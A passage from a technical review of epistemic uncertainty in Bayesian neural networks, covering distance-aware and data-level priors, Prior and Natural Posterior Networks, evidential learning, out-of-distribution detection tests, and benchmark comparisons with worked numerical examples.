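In the straight-line model, this means replacing $w$ with a function $w(x)$. With the kernel $\exp(-(x - x')^2)$ and the same label of 2 at $x = 1$, the prediction at $x = 1$ still has mean 1 and epistemic variance 0.5. At $x = 3$ it has mean 0.05 and variance 9.0, whereas a single shared weight gives mean 3 and variance 4.5. The model is more uncertain away from the data, but it also no longer extrapolates the line.

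A different kernel can keep such a belief. Karaletsos and Bui trained several models on 100 points from a sine wave and tested them both between the training points and outside their range:

| Model | Error between the points | Error outside the range | Negative log-likelihood outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian prior, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.12 | 4.34 | 10.98 |
| Standard Gaussian prior, mean-field inference | 0.17 | 3.51 | 88.12 |
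| Local prior, squared-exponential kernel | 0.11 | 0.74 | 1.50 |
| Local prior, periodic kernel | 0.11 | 0.12 | −0.69 |
| Gaussian process, squared-exponential kernel | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian process, periodic kernel | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.83 |

The local priors did far better than the standard ones outside the training range, though a plain Gaussian process with the same kernel did slightly better. Knowing that the function is periodic helps a modeller much more than only asking for uncertainty away from the data.

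One Gaussian process covers the weights at all inputs, so the model defines a single distribution over functions. In practice, the approximation weakens the dependence between inputs. The full covariance matrix has a row for every combination of weight and input, so Karaletsos and Bui keep only its diagonal once they have sampled the unit vectors and a set of 50 summary points. Any remaining correlation between predictions at two inputs comes from those shared samples.

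The widening isn't guaranteed, because the method learns the kernel's settings from the labels. If the learned lengthscale is very long, the weights become the same for every input and the model reduces to an ordinary network. Karaletsos and Bui regard this flexibility as an advantage.

### A prior on the data

Vashishtha (2026), in *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution*, puts no prior on the weights. The unknown is the distribution $G$ that generates the examples, inputs and labels together, and its prior is a Dirichlet process. This is a distribution over distributions with two settings, a base measure $F_0$ that serves as a first guess at $G$ and a concentration $\alpha$ that acts like a number of imaginary observations. After $n$ examples, the posterior is another Dirichlet process, with concentration $\alpha + n$ and base measure

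$$\frac{n}{\alpha + n} F_n + \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n} F_0,$$

where $F_n$ puts equal probability on each observed example. To sample a network from the posterior:

1. Draw some artificial examples, with inputs and labels, from $F_0$.
2. Give all the examples random weights that sum to 1. On average, the artificial ones get a share of $\alpha / (\alpha + n)$.
3. Train a network from scratch on the weighted examples.

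The sampled networks agree where there are real examples, because those outweigh the artificial ones. Elsewhere they disagree, because each network fits its own random labels.

Vashishtha tested this on 300 points arranged in a ring around a hole of radius 1. The artificial inputs were uniform over a surrounding square and their labels came from a wide Gaussian, with $\alpha = 10$ and 50 artificial examples per network. On average, about six of the 50 land in the hole. Across ten networks, the epistemic uncertainty was 1.41 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits) in the hole and 0.18 on the ring. A deep ensemble gave 0.29 and 0.06, and mean-field variational inference gave 0.07 and 0.09, so it was slightly more certain in the hole than on the data. Training took about as long as for the ensemble.

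Each sample is one network, so its predictions at different inputs come from the same function. The samples depend on the architecture and training procedure, as in a deep ensemble. The base measure determines where the model is uncertain, and it has no influence outside the square. A uniform base measure works in two dimensions, but for photographs it would produce images of random pixels. Such images did little to improve detection when Cinquin and colleagues used them as measurement points.

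Adding data in any region also shrinks the prior's share everywhere. With 300 examples on the ring, the artificial labels' share is about 3%, and with 300,000 it is about 0.003%, although the hole still contains no data. In theory, a flexible network trained to convergence would still fit the artificial labels, but in practice they may have a negligible effect on training.

Vashishtha encountered this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent may collect 100,000 unrewarded steps before it finds a reward. Vashishtha weighted each step in the count by the network's prediction error, so that familiar steps hardly reduce the prior's share. In a test that requires 20 correct moves in a row, the agent found a reliable solution in all ten runs, after about 600 attempts on average. An ensemble of 20 networks needed about 5,200. With $\alpha$ close to zero, and so no artificial examples, the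 agent never succeeded. This is strong evidence that the base measure drives the exploration. However, because the count depends on prediction errors, the share of the artificial examples no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

### Networks that output a Dirichlet

The section on class probabilities introduced networks that output the concentrations of a Dirichlet for each input. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that ordinary training can't teach a network how large these concentrations should be. If the concentrations are $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ are the logits, the mean of the Dirichlet is the softmax. Adding 5 to every logit multiplies the concentrations by about 148 but doesn't change the mean, so the usual loss doesn't change either.

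They therefore train on both familiar and novel inputs, using the sharp and flat targets described earlier:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{training } x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(\hat{\alpha}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big) + \mathbb{E}_{\text{novel } x}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(1, \dots, 1) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{Dir}(\hat{\alpha})$ is the sharp target. When tested on telling CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images, a Prior Network scored 98.5, compared with 90.8 for an ordinary network and 90.6 for one using dropout, on the same scale as the table above.

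Measuring spread separately is most useful when the familiar inputs are ambiguous. Malinin and Gales added heavy noise to MNIST digits and tried to separate them from characters in other alphabets. The entropy of an ordinary network's predictions scored 58.4, close to guessing, because the predictions were uncertain for both. The spread of the Prior Network's Dirichlet scored 99.8.

A Prior Network treats an input as far from the training data when it resembles the novel examples used in training. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021) showed in *Natural Posterior Network* how narrow this criterion can be. They trained a later version of the Prior Network on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as the novel examples, and tested it on SVHN, on photographs of celebrities (CelebA) and on images with pixel values outside the normal range. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, another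 detection score for which 100 is perfect.

| Model | SVHN | CelebA | Unscaled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, trained with SVHN | 99.9 | 59.6 | 38.3 |
| Natural Posterior Network | 77.8 | 76.9 | 94.9 |
| Ensemble of Natural Posterior Networks | 83.2 | 82.1 | 98.9 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.5 | 74.2 | 89.2 |

The Prior Network was almost perfect on the images it was trained on and the worst of the four on the others. The modeller also chooses the total of $\hat{\alpha}$ in advance, so the network's confidence on training inputs doesn't depend on how many labels there were.

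### Evidence from a density

Natural Posterior Networks need no novel examples. They combine a fixed prior count with evidence that depends on how common an input's features are in the training data:

1. A network turns the input into a short feature vector $z$.
2. A linear layer and a softmax turn $z$ into class probabilities $\chi_k$.
3. A normalising flow, which is a model that learns a probability density, gives the density of $z$. Multiplying it by a constant, the budget, gives the evidence $n$.
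4. The output is a Dirichlet with concentrations $1 + n \chi_k$, where the 1 is the prior count.

This is the usual Bayesian update of a Dirichlet with $n$ labels, except that the labels are imaginary. The density must integrate to 1, so raising the evidence at the training inputs lowers it elsewhere.

Suppose there are three classes and the softmax gives all its probability to the first. With evidence of 100, the concentrations are 101, 1 and 1, so the first class has probability $101/103$, or 98.1%. With evidence near 0, all three concentrations are close to 1 and each class has probability of about one third. The table shows the values in between, for a single feature with a standard Gaussian density and a budget that makes the evidence 100 at the density's peak.

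| Feature value | Evidence | First class, prior count 1 | First class, prior count 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 13.5 | 87.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 51.3% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.0004 | 33.3% | 100% |

With a prior count of 0, the total amount of evidence cancels from the prediction, so a ten-thousandth of a label gives the same class probabilities as a hundred labels split the same way. The Dirichlet's total concentration still falls as the evidence shrinks, but a user who sees only the class probabilities won't see this drop. With no evidence at all, the prediction is $0/0$ and the distribution is improper.

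The budget determines which inputs count as far from the training data. Making it ten times larger raises the prediction at a feature value of 3 from 51% to 86%. Charpentier and colleagues scale the budget with the number of features rather than the number of labels. A dataset ten times larger with the same distribution would therefore have the same density and give the same evidence, so the method fails the first test.

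They prove that, under mild conditions on a ReLU network, the evidence falls to zero as an input moves infinitely far from the origin in almost any direction. This property, which ordinary ReLU networks lack, probably explains the high scores on unscaled images. The theorem doesn't cover inputs at ordinary distances, where the features matter most. They note that a network trained to classify shapes would probably miss a change of colour, because its features need not encode colour.

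These networks also have no distribution over functions. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, observe that using a single setting of the weights rules out the epistemic uncertainty that comes from a posterior over them. The network outputs only a separate Dirichlet at each input. Suppose a three-class network has no evidence about two nearly identical photographs of a fox and gives each a flat Dirichlet. Their labels agree with probability one half if the photographs share the same unknown class probabilities, but one third if those probabilities are independent. The network's output doesn't determine which case holds, and a label for one photograph can't change the prediction for the other without more training.

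### What learned evidence measures

The word "evidence" suggests a count of labels, but the loss doesn't make the network count anything. Charpentier and colleagues minimise the expected negative log-likelihood minus $\lambda$ times the entropy of the Dirichlet, which rewards spread. Suppose that at some input a fraction $p_k$ of the labels belong to class $k$. If the network could choose any distribution there, the best one would be

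$$\mathrm{Dir}\left(1 + \frac{p_1}{\lambda}, \dots, 1 + \frac{p_K}{\lambda}\right).$$

The total evidence is $1/\lambda$ however many labels the input has, so with $\lambda = 0.01$ it is always 100. It would equal the number of labels only if the modeller set $\lambda$ to one divided by that number, which differs between inputs. In a Natural Posterior Network, the density limits how freely the evidence can vary, but this loss does not tie the scale of the evidence to the amount of data.

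Setting $\lambda$ to zero makes the evidence infinite, so the distribution shrinks to a point. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses evidential learning to model clicks on search results, cites proofs of this result for evidential losses. It describes the method as a heuristic and relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) compared the learned distributions with a reference distribution and found that they generally do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. It attributes this to the penalty, which creates an "uncertainty budget", as in the formula above. The uncertainty estimates therefore have no quantitative meaning, although they may still rank inputs correctly. These methods probably detect novel inputs well because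 that requires only a ranking.

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the usual training penalty suppresses evidence only for the wrong classes, so evidence for the right class grows too large. It also proves that a prior count of 1 minimises a bound on the model's error. This gives some support to the usual choice of 1, though that choice need not minimise the error itself.

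A different problem is that the gradient vanishes when the evidence is zero. In *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025), a network that used a ReLU to produce its evidence was trained on four MNIST digits. It gave two of them zero evidence, and its accuracy stopped improving.

In *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) argue that standard evidential learning mixes up aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which makes it overconfident on novel inputs. They estimate the label distribution and the input density separately, much as Natural Posterior Networks do, and report better calibration when the input distribution changes.

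That leaves the modeller to choose the scale of the evidence. A common measure of epistemic uncertainty is the vacuity, the number of classes divided by the total concentration, which is 1 for a flat Dirichlet and 0.03 in the example with evidence of 100. Hofman and colleagues used a penalty weight of 1 for evidential learning on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet, so a vacuity of 0.3 need not represent the same uncertainty in both networks.

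## Testing what the model reports on novel inputs

Ordinary Bayesian neural networks often fail to become less certain away from their training data. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that exact inference would not solve this problem, although many people blame the approximation to the posterior. Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the functions that fit the labels, but whether those functions disagree about a novel input depends on which functions the prior allowed.

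Their simplest example is a model with only two hypotheses, $g(x) = x$ and $h(x) = x + 1$, and noise variance 1. If $g$ generates 20 labels at inputs between −1 and 1, the posterior odds in favour of $g$ are typically about 22,000 to 1, and the model is as certain at $x = 1{,}000$ as it is among the training inputs. That certainty is justified if one of the two hypotheses is true everywhere, but labels at inputs between −1 and 1 cannot test that assumption.

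### The gap between two training points

Gaussian processes allow the same comparison without any approximation. With training inputs at −1 and +1 and noise variance 0.01, we can compute the variance that remains at the midpoint, 0. The variance formula from the first section uses the inputs and the kernel but not the labels.

The linear kernel $1 + xx'$ describes straight lines with a random intercept and slope. The covariance between −1 and +1 is 0, so the matrix $K + \sigma^2 I$ is 2.01 times the identity, and the covariance between 0 and each training input is 1. The variance at 0 is therefore

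$$1 - \frac{1^2 + 1^2}{2.01} \approx 0.005.$$

Under the squared-exponential kernel $\exp(-(x - x')^2 / (2 \times 0.3^2))$, the covariance between 0 and each training input is only 0.0039, and the variance at 0 is

$$1 - \frac{2 \times 0.0039^2}{1.01} \approx 0.99997.$$

The table gives the variance at four inputs, with two more kernels for comparison. The last row uses the kernel of the infinitely wide ReLU network from the section on Gaussian weight priors.

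| Kernel | At 0 | At 1 (training input) | At 3 | At 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.50 |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Squared-exponential, length scale 3 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| ReLU network, infinite width | 0.086 | 0.010 | 1.03 | 21 |

All four models are equally certain at the training inputs. The linear model is even more certain in the middle of the gap, because the height of a line midway between two points is the average of its heights at those points. The ReLU network becomes very uncertain at an input of 10 but keeps only about 6% of its prior variance in the gap.

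D'Angelo and Henning explain why the squared-exponential kernel detects novel inputs well. The posterior variance has the form

$$k(x^*, x^*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i(x^*)\, k(x^*, x_i),$$

where the weights $\beta_i$ depend on the inputs. For a squared-exponential kernel the first term is constant, and the second is a sum of bumps centred on the training inputs, much like a standard estimate of how common an input is. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data.

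This reasoning fails for ReLU networks, as Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe also point out in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021). The prior variance of these networks grows with the size of the input, and their kernel doesn't measure closeness. In the example above, the output at 1 has a variance of 2, but its covariance with the output at 3 is 3.02. Even for the squared-exponential kernel, the comparison with a density gets much worse as the number of input dimensions grows.

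### What sampled networks do

To test whether the infinite-width results carry over to ordinary networks, D'Angelo and Henning sampled finite networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a dataset with two clusters. Even at moderate widths, the pattern of uncertainty resembled that of the matching Gaussian process. For very wide networks, this follows from the posterior convergence mentioned earlier, which Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*.

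The pattern changed with the activation function. Networks with cosine activations gave uncertainty much like that of the squared-exponential kernel. So did networks whose units respond only to inputs near a centre, except towards the edges of the plot. The prior places those centres around the origin, so no unit responds to inputs far from it. There, every sampled network outputs roughly its bias, and the uncertainty shrinks.

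The weight prior also affects uncertainty on novel inputs. D'Angelo and Henning fitted one network to a one-dimensional dataset with two Gaussian priors, one of which divided the weight variance by the network's width. The network fitted the data well with both priors, but its uncertainty away from the data was very different. Good test accuracy is therefore no evidence that a prior gives sensible uncertainty on novel inputs.

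Another test used an infinitely wide ReLU network to separate pairs of MNIST digits from 1,000 training examples. The most uncertain test digit had a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain FashionMNIST picture of clothing. This shows that the two ranges overlap, but not how often the model is more uncertain about a digit than about a picture of clothing.

### ReLU classifiers far from the data

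Earlier work studied inputs extremely far from the data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. If we keep scaling up an input, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits grow linearly with the input. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that an ordinary ReLU classifier's confidence then approaches 100% for almost any starting input.

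Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the limit below 100% in two-class problems. If the log-odds have mean $m$ and variance $v$, the predicted probability is approximately

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v / 8}}.$$

Far from the training data, the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to the input, so $z$ approaches a constant. The table shows this for log-odds $wx$.

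| Distribution of $w$ | Confidence at $x = 1$ | At $x = 10$ | At $x = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 73% | 99.995% | 100% |
| Mean 1, variance 0.5 | 71% | 90% | 91% |
| Mean 1, variance 5 | 64% | 67% | 67% |
| Mean 1, variance 0.5, plus a term with variance $x^3/3$ | 70% | 69% | 57% |

At a very large input, each sampled weight gives a prediction of almost exactly 0 or 1, depending on the weight's sign. The average prediction is therefore the probability that $w$ is positive, which is 92% for a variance of 0.5 (the approximation gives 91%). This limit is below 100% but may still be far too high.

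The theorem holds for any Gaussian over the weights, whether or not it comes from Bayesian inference, and a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough. For a Laplace approximation, Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a larger prior variance lowers the model's confidence. They advise against simply making the prior as wide as possible, because a very wide prior also makes the model underconfident near the training data, as in the third row at $x = 1$.

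The same three researchers addressed the remaining overconfidence in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). The output variance of a network with finitely many ReLU units grows with the square of the distance. They add a Gaussian process that represents infinitely many ReLU units spread over the whole input space, and its variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the mean, so the confidence falls towards an even split between the classes, as in the last row. The method works on a trained network and leaves its mean output almost unchanged.

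The extra variance is zero at the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie. If the training points are at −1 and +1, the method therefore adds no variance at 0, the middle of the gap between them. Applying the method to the network's internal features as well as its inputs improves the uncertainty estimates at ordinary distances, but the guarantee applies only in the limit of infinite distance.

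### Do network priors deserve trust?

Gelada and Buckman made a more general attack on Bayesian neural networks in a blog post. They call a prior generalisation-agnostic if it gives similar probability to functions that generalise well and functions that generalise badly. To construct a bad function, they add wrongly labelled examples to a correct training set $D$ and train a network to fit everything. The result fits $D$ perfectly and fails on test data. The true function $f^*$ and the bad function $f_\theta$ both have likelihood 1 on $D$, so

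$$\frac{p(f^* \mid D)}{p(f_\theta \mid D)} = \frac{p(f^*)}{p(f_\theta)}.$$

If the prior doesn't favour $f^*$, the posterior doesn't either, however large $D$ is.

Suppose every input has one of two labels, and the prior gives equal probability to every possible labelling. However many labels the model has seen, it gives each label a 50% probability on an unseen input. If the prior instead gives half its probability to one simple rule and spreads the rest equally over all labellings, then after 10 labels that agree with the rule, the odds in its favour are 1,024 to 1. The model then gives the rule's label a 99.95% probability on an unseen input.

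Wilson agrees that such a prior would be useless. He notes that a vague prior placed directly on functions amounts to white noise, in which the value at one input gives no information about the value at any other. He argues that a vague prior on weights does not have this effect, because the architecture gives the functions structure, as described in the first section, and this same structure makes ordinary training generalise. He adds that critics have to compare an imperfect prior with the alternative, usually a single network that ignores epistemic uncertainty.

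Gelada and Buckman doubt that the architecture is enough to make the prior favor good solutions. They argue that a Gaussian prior gives similar density to nearby weight settings, and that training moves the weights only slightly from their starting values, whether the labels are right or wrong. Good and bad solutions should therefore have similar prior probability. But as the first section explained, the density at a single weight setting is a poor guide to the prior probability of a function. The good solutions may fill a far larger volume of weight space.

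They also have to explain why Bayesian networks predict well on test data. They offer the speculation that the approximations are too crude to reach the true posterior, which they consider useless. The later experiments with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo make this unlikely, because the method closest to the exact posterior was also the most accurate on CIFAR-10.

Wilson therefore has the stronger argument about test images that resemble the training images, but the evidence is much weaker for other inputs. The same kind of sampling did far worse than ordinary training on heavily pixelated images. Gelada and Buckman reasonably demand that Bayesians show evidence for their priors, and Bayesians need to show it separately for novel inputs.

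### Generalising and staying unsure

D'Angelo and Henning claim that generalizing well can conflict with being uncertain on novel inputs. They fitted Gaussian processes to data from a periodic function. The periodic kernel had a higher marginal likelihood than the squared-exponential kernel and a lower test error (0.014 versus 0.029). The errors varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.016. But the periodic model did not become uncertain outside the training range, because under its kernel a label at one input is as informative about the function a hundred periods later as it is at that input.

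They support this with PAC-Bayes bounds, which guarantee a limit on a model's test error. These bounds are tighter when the posterior fits the data and stays close to the prior. A prior restricted to periodic functions needs to change less to fit periodic data than a flexible prior does. But high uncertainty on novel inputs requires a flexible prior, under which many different functions fit the training data.

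Whether this confidence is a problem depends on what the uncertainty is for. A prior that generalises far beyond the data is harmful mainly when its assumption is false. If the function is periodic, the confident prediction a hundred periods away is correct, and flagging it would be a mistake. If the modeller wants to know whether the input is unfamiliar, a separate model of the inputs would be more suitable than the prediction's uncertainty.

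### A test protocol

A modeller can check for most of these problems before relying on a network. The checks need to measure how much sampled networks disagree, because the total entropy of a prediction is also high for familiar but ambiguous inputs.

1. Score near and far novel inputs separately. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 supplies near inputs (similar photographs of other classes), and house numbers or textures supply far ones. Failure on near inputs alone suggests that the prior favours functions that treat new classes as variations of the old ones. Failure on far inputs suggests that it extends the fitted pattern everywhere, like the linear kernel.
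2. Shift the inputs in directions that shouldn't matter, for example by adding noise to pixels that were always black. If accuracy collapses, the prior has left large random weights on features that the training data never tested. If the direction might matter, as with an untried drug dose, the failure to look for is a confident prediction.
3. Cut a gap in the training data between two clusters, refit the model and look at the predictions there. Confident errors mean that the prior's functions vary too slowly or can't bend inside the gap.
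4. Train the same network with the same prior on growing subsets of the data. If uncertainty near the new data doesn't fall, the prior or penalty is too strong, or its strength grows with the dataset. If it falls just as fast at distant inputs, the prior allows too few functions, as in the two-hypothesis example.
5. Halve and double the prior's standard deviation and refit. Where the reported uncertainty changes in proportion, it comes from the prior and not from the data.
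6. Search for inputs about which the model is certain and compare them with the training data. D'Angelo and Henning propose this because no collection of novel datasets can cover everything unfamiliar. If the search finds inputs that look nothing like the data, the prior is producing certainty where there is no evidence.

Sensitivity to the prior scale is not a fault in itself. In the two-point example, doubling the prior standard deviation raises the variance at 0 from 1 to 4 under the squared-exponential kernel with length scale 0.3. Under the linear kernel, the variance stays at 0.005 because the two labels fix the line almost completely. The linear model passes the scale check even though its certainty comes entirely from assuming that the function is a line. The modeller should therefore also vary the kernel, activation function or architecture.

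D'Angelo and Henning tried the search for confident inputs only on small problems, and in a space of images it would be much harder.

### Uncertainty that does not shrink

Checking the effect of more data requires care because a single label can increase epistemic uncertainty. Suppose hypothesis A gives every label a 90% chance of being positive, hypothesis B gives 10%, and A has a prior probability of 0.9. The epistemic uncertainty about the next label is 0.21 bits. A positive label reduces it to 0.03 bits, but a surprising negative label makes the hypotheses equally likely and raises it to 0.53 bits. The average over both labels, weighted by their predicted probabilities, is 0.12 bits, which is lower than the initial uncertainty.

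*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* proves that this average can never rise under exact inference when the examples are independent draws. It also proposes a second requirement, that uncertainty should grow when a model gains extra parameters. In its experiments with deep ensembles, dropout and evidential networks, larger networks gave lower estimates of epistemic uncertainty, which the paper attributes to poor approximations of the posterior. The second requirement applies only when the smaller model is a restricted version of the larger one with the same prior. Dividing the weight variance by the width breaks that condition, so a modeller who uses this scaling should expect uncertainty to level off as width increases, though a steady decline would still be suspicious.

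In *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, Fisher and Marzouk (2025) asked whether predictions become certain when the network grows along with the data. They replaced the Gaussian prior on the hidden weights with 200,000 fixed draws from it and kept a Gaussian prior on the output weights. With the hidden weights fixed at one draw, the model is a linear regression, so the exact predictive distribution over all the draws is a weighted mixture of Gaussians. This mixture often had several peaks, each from a different set of hidden weights that fitted the data. A method that explores only the area around one peak would miss the others.

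Random draws might miss the best hidden weights, so Fisher and Marzouk also constructed 1,000 settings that should all explain the labels as well as possible. These settings still made different predictions. When the number of examples, the input dimension and the width grew in proportion, the predictive distribution did not narrow, and in the reported cases its variance increased.

This finding complicates Wilson's expectation that the posterior will collapse as data accumulate. But the networks had only two layers, the inputs were random Gaussian vectors, and the second prior used the labels to choose the settings, which an ordinary prior does not. The networks also grew with the dataset, which is different from adding data to a fixed network, so the result is not a reason to accept a model that fails the fourth check.

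### What an estimate of epistemic uncertainty leaves out

Suppose the true weight in the straight-line model is 2, and the modeller chose a prior variance of 0.1. After the label 2 at $x = 1$, the posterior mean is 0.18 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.30, so the true weight is six standard deviations from the mean. The model's epistemic uncertainty is small because the prior is narrow, and it doesn't account for the chance that the prior is wrong.

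In *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) generalise this criticism. They trained a deep ensemble on a function that oscillates quickly with almost no noise on the left and changes slowly with a lot of noise on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from learning the oscillations, and all the networks made similar errors there. The ensemble therefore reported low epistemic uncertainty and included these errors in its estimate of label noise.

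They also measured how much the predictions would vary if the data were collected again. They drew 20 datasets, trained 10 networks on each, and compared the spread of the predictions with each method's estimate. A deep ensemble trains every network on the same dataset, so it captures only the variation from random starts. Every method they tested underestimated the total variation. They recommend treating the estimates as lower bounds and checking for bias separately on held-out data.

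Their claim that a complete estimate is unattainable needs a qualification for Bayesian models. In the straight-line model with a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.5. If the true weight is a draw from that prior, the average squared error is also 0.5. Half of that error comes from noise in the label and half from the prior pulling the estimate towards zero. So with exact inference and the right prior, the posterior variance includes the bias, on average. The advice to treat the estimate as a lower bound is still sound for real networks, because nobody knows that their prior is right.

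Jiménez and colleagues also warn against judging epistemic uncertainty only by whether it detects novel inputs. The result depends on which novel inputs are tested, and a method may detect them for reasons unrelated to what it would learn from more data.

### Checking how a model updates

A model that follows Bayes' rule can't expect its own predictions to move in a particular direction. In the example with hypotheses A and B, the current probability of a positive label is 0.82. After one more label it will be 0.89 if that label is positive and 0.50 if it is negative, and $0.82 \times 0.89 + 0.18 \times 0.50$ is again 0.82. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, call this property coherence and measure departures from it:

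1. Draw possible new labels from the model's own predictions.
2. Update the model on them and record the new prediction at a test input.
3. Repeat many times, and average the new predictions.
4. Divide the squared distance between this average and the current prediction by the typical squared spread of the new predictions around their average.

The result, the incoherence ratio, is zero for a coherent model, and computing it takes no test data. It can expose some badly designed input-dependent priors. For example, the earlier prior whose variance was the average squared training input gives a mean prediction of 1 at $x = 1$. If a label is due at $x = 3$ and the model recomputes its prior when the label arrives, the model's expected mean prediction at $x = 1$ becomes 1.08.

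Reason and colleagues found that the ratio was indistinguishable from zero in models that updated exactly. They also tested eight approximate models on choosing which data to collect, using two formulas that are equivalent under exact inference. The formulas led to different choices in 26% to 80% of decisions, depending on the model.

More accurate models aren't always more coherent. TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network, had the best predictions on seven of eight datasets but was much less coherent than a Laplace approximation on the classification tasks. When the two formulas disagreed, the resulting loss depended on the model's accuracy, not its incoherence ratio. The measure also can't detect a bad fixed prior when inference is exact. For example, the Gaussian process with the linear kernel is perfectly coherent, however wrong its predictions in the gap are.

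### Current benchmark results

Hofman and colleagues compared how well 23 uncertainty methods detect novel inputs. The table uses the same detection score as the table for distance-aware priors, and guessing scores 50.

| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Bayesian network, Bayes by Backprop | 74.8 | 77.8 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
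| Laplace approximation | 78.5 | 82.1 | 86.8 | 90.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |

The credal wrapper turns an ensemble's predictions into a set of plausible distributions instead of averaging them. The Bayesian network did no better than a single ordinary network in any column of the results table. Bayes by Backprop is a mean-field method, so the benchmark can't distinguish the effect of a poor prior from that of a poor approximation.

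The Natural Posterior Network from the previous section scored 25.6 and 22.0 on CIFAR-10, so it was usually more certain about the novel images than about the familiar ones. The paper that introduced it reported good detection on CIFAR-10. Scores so far below 50, together with the network's poor results at recognising its own errors, may reflect a problem with this training run as much as with the method.

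The choice of measure can matter more than the choice of method. A deep ensemble trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100 scored 90.1 with the entropy-based measure from the first section, 89.3 with one based on squared differences, and 79.9 with one based on the most likely class. The last measure is zero whenever all the networks predict the same class, which they do for most images, familiar or novel.

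Epistemic uncertainty is meant to show where more labels would help, so it should be most useful in active learning. In Hofman and colleagues' tests on two tabular datasets, no method without a calibration step clearly beat an ordinary network that selected examples whose two most likely classes had the closest predicted probabilities. On one dataset, the Bayesian network averaged 32% accuracy over the labelling rounds when it selected examples by epistemic uncertainty, while an ordinary network averaged 88% with randomly selected examples.
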